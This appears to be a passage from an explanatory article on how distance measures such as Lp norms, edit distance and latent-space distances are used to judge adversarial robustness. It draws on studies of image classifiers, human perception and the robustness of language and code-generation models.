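With ordinarily trained networks, all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and network kept at least 95% of their uncapped success rate under some cap on pixel changes of 32/255 or lower. At the tightest such cap, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to a pixel value fell by a median of 80%. The changes also spread across more pixel values, with a median increase of 177% in the squared L1 distance divided by the squared L2 distance. This ratio is 1 for a single change of 1 and 4 for four changes of 0.25.

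The attack has to stay within the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues ran FMN without a cap and clipped the result afterwards, its success rate on one CIFAR-10 network was 3.8%, compared with about 92% when they enforced the cap at every step.

In a linear classifier where 100 pixels have weights within 5% of the largest, spreading the change evenly across them lengthens the L1 distance by only about 5%. However, the experiment counted errors within a fixed budget, so it doesn't show that the nearest L1 error stays equally close under a cap. Adversarially trained networks also gave mixed results. On two of them, both trained against L∞ changes, the L1 version of APGD met the 95% standard only without a cap.

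### Changing the units of one feature

Rescaling an input feature can move the nearest error without changing any of the classifier's predictions. Suppose the feature a in the toy classifier is a length in metres. If we record it in units of ten metres instead, the input (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.06, 0.8), and the weight on a rises from 3 to 30 to compensate.

Under L2, the nearest error now lowers a by 0.327 metres and b by only 0.004 metres. In the old units, it lies at about (0.273, 0.796) instead of (0.48, 0.64). Under L1, the nearest error used to change only b and now changes only a. L0 is unaffected because it counts how many coordinates change, regardless of how much each one changes.

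The choice of distance matters most for tables of data, where features such as a person's age and income have no common unit. The previous section's scaling by standard deviation suits questions about noise, but questions about an attacker who can alter one feature more easily than another require a different scale.

Pixel values share a scale, but many networks first divide each colour channel by its own standard deviation, so a distance measured after that step differs from one measured before it. Shirian and colleagues avoided the problem by treating this division as part of the classifier and measuring every change on the original 0-to-1 scale.

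### Distance and what people see

Researchers often use a small Lp distance as a sign that two images look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for images to look alike.

Two images can look alike and still be far apart in L2 distance, because a slight shift or rotation changes almost every pixel value. In two examples that fooled a network, the altered 32 × 32 photographs still looked like the originals, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values had changed and the L2 distance was at least 15.8. The mean L2 distance for the Carlini-Wagner attack on similar photographs was 0.17.

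To test whether a small distance is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images. Each person saw unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, or images altered about as much but designed to mislead people as well as the network. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

| Distance and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Meant to mislead people |
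|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L2 and L∞ changes are large compared with those from minimum-norm attacks. An L2 distance of 6 is about 35 times the Carlini-Wagner mean on CIFAR-10, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual budget of 8/255. The experiment therefore shows what budgets this large permit. Sharif and colleagues warn against concluding that earlier adversarial examples were visible.

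L2 distance can also be a poor guide to whether a person would see the same digit. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3 in a random direction would move it 8.4, but a person would probably still read it as a 7.

Changes of the same measured size can also look very different. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which ten people viewed images from four attacks with the same L∞ budget and picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two.

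Replacing Lp with another formula has not solved the problem of matching human perception. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that it gave photographs of two different animals a higher score (0.89) than one of those photographs and a noisy copy of itself (0.77). *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested people's ability to notice small changes and found that the results did not fit any Lp norm, SSIM, the features of a deep network or the earth mover's distance, a form of Wasserstein distance.

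LPIPS, a learned measure, compares the features that a trained network computes from two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used it to limit attacks and compared it with people's judgements of whether two images were the same. LPIPS handles small shifts better than Lp distances do. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), an attack limited to 8/255 had a mean LPIPS distance of 0.067, close to the 0.074 for a harmless change, cropping two pixels and resizing the image.

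The main reply to this criticism is that a crude distance can still expose unacceptable failures. If a person reads an altered digit correctly and the classifier does not, the classifier has made a mistake regardless of which distance is used. The "ordinary attack" column supports this, since people labelled the L0 and L2 images there about as well as the unaltered ones.

The measured distance reflects only the errors that the attack finds, so a classifier with a large L2 distance to failure may still fail when the camera turns by a few degrees.

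### When the correct label changes

A changed answer is an error only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the true class is A above 0 and B below 0. A perfect classifier switches from A to B at 0, and a flawed one switches at −0.3. For the input 0.5, an attack that searches for the nearest changed answer finds it at a distance of 0.5 for the perfect classifier and 0.8 for the flawed one.

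The perfect classifier looks less robust, although it makes no errors. The flawed classifier wrongly answers A between −0.3 and 0, and the nearest of these errors is 0.5 away. The attack instead returns a point just below −0.3, which the flawed classifier labels correctly.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call errors like those between −0.3 and 0 "invariance adversarial examples". They made examples for MNIST by taking a digit, finding a training image of another class, and shifting and rotating that image to bring it as close as possible to the digit. For L0, they then copied only parts of the difference onto the original digit. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels were the same new digit.

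The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average when it succeeded. With an L∞ limit of 0.4, the automatic attack succeeded on 37% and editing by hand succeeded on 88%.

These images undermined a formal guarantee that one network would keep the correct answer on 87% of test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time, but it matched the label people gave the altered image only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the right answer never changes within 0.4.

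No simple distance can avoid this problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Such a distance would let anyone classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the classification task.

The closest misclassified points of ordinary networks are usually too near the original image for this to matter. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, their mean L∞ distance was 0.13. It matters more for robust networks, because an attack has to change the image more to fool them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that got 74% of images right under AutoAttack at 8/255. They estimated from a small human study that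 the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the attacked images. Those images would make up more than a third of the network's apparent errors, but most of the errors would still be real.

Some altered images have no correct label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for changes of at least a given size that left the classifier's answer the same. A CIFAR-10 network kept its original answers with almost complete confidence at L2 distances of about 16, where the photographs had become coloured noise. A second network, not used in the attack, gave 48.5% of these images their original labels. An ordinary attack would record no failure at these points, although a useful classifier should not be confident about them.

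### Latent codes and image patches

A generative model can supply a distance that follows the content of an image more closely. Its decoder turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, and similar codes tend to give images with similar content. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) searched for the smallest change to the code that makes a classifier fail. The resulting images are usually plausible, so the errors are closer to ones that might occur naturally.

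In tests of five classifiers on each of three image tasks, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more robust when distance was measured in latent space. Accuracy was not linked to robustness against small pixel changes. However, for classifiers that resisted pixel changes, the nearest errors in latent space looked more different from the original image.

These distances depend on the generative model. A second model trained on the same photographs may arrange them differently, which would change the distances much as changing the units of a feature does. The search also cannot find a misclassified image that the decoder cannot produce. If the search begins by encoding a real photograph, it starts from the model's reconstruction, which may differ from the photograph.

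A limit on the latent code does not guarantee that a change is hard to see either. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCOOTER* that some recent attacks set an Lp budget on the latent code and none on the pixels. They tested three attacks that alter colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, with 346 people. People noticed the changes made by all six.

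*Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) instead compares two images by cutting each into patches and measuring the Wasserstein distance between the two collections of patches. If an image has two patches with brightnesses 0.2 and 0.9, swapping them gives an L∞ distance of 0.7 but a patch distance of zero, because the collection is the same. An attack that uses this distance can therefore move an object, or make larger changes than an Lp limit would allow.

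An attack could also shuffle a photograph into nonsense without adding to the distance if the patches were small enough. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by using patches of several sizes, so the distance depends on which sizes they choose. The exact distance is also too hard to compute during an attack, so they train a second network to estimate it.

### Text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attack like Carlini and Wagner's can't change the text itself in small steps, as it can with the brightness of a pixel, because no token lies 1% of the way from "good" to "bad". Subtracting one text's token numbers from another's doesn't give a meaningful distance either, because the numbers are arbitrary and the texts may differ in length.

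One substitute is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. *AdaptDel* (2025) calls a text classifier robust within distance r if no set of up to r edits changes its answer. Edit distance has the same weakness as L0 on images. Inserting "not" into a film review reverses its meaning with a single edit, while a faithful paraphrase may need dozens.

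Edit distance still allows a lower bound on the distance to failure. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculate the most that one character edit can change the margin of a convolutional text classifier. If the margin is 5 and one edit changes it by at most 2, two edits cannot cause an error. Their formula measures the weights of the last layer with the dual norm, as in the linear case. For 38.8% of the texts in a collection of news articles, they proved that the classifier was correct and would stay correct after any single edit. The proof extended to any two edits for 13.9% of the texts.

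Another approach perturbs the vectors that a language model assigns to its tokens, since vectors can change gradually. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) makes L∞ changes small enough that each vector still corresponds to the same token. The changes are meant to corrupt the model's reasoning while leaving its final answer correct. They reveal instability inside the model, but nobody could cause this failure by typing a different question. Replacing a real token, on the other hand, can move its vector a long way. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a radius within which a model should be stable, but acknowledges that some token changes exceed it.

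Distances between a model's internal vectors can still be informative. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) compared these vectors for paraphrases of the same request. The paraphrase that produced the worst response tended to lie relatively far from the original, and larger distances went with larger drops in quality.

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, carried the idea of a minimal distance to failure over to models that write programs. Their method works as follows:

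1. Create many versions of a programming task by replacing words with others that occur in similar contexts.
2. Measure each version's distance from the original with one of eight text measures, such as edit distance.
3. Give the versions to the model in order of distance.
4. Stop when the resulting program behaves differently from the one the model wrote for the original task.

The search tests versions in order of distance, so the first failure it finds is the closest among the versions created. It is the true nearest failure only if those versions include every allowed version up to that distance, which is hard to guarantee. Otherwise, its distance is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, as is the distance to a point found by an attack.

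There are also gaps between possible text inputs. If the versions of a text lie at distances 1, 2, 4 and 7 from the original and the model first fails at 7, the largest safe distance is 4 and the distance to failure is 7. The two numbers are equal for images with continuous pixel values but can differ for text, so Paul and colleagues report both for text.

They tested four older models, including Codex and Gemini Pro 1.0, and could rank them with confidence. The models were less robust on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. The test compares two programs by the same model, so it counts a change in behaviour as a failure even if the original program was wrong. Some versions of the request also alter the task. For example, one replaces "character" with "protagonist" in a request to replace a character in a piece of text, so a program that behaves differently may not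 be wrong.
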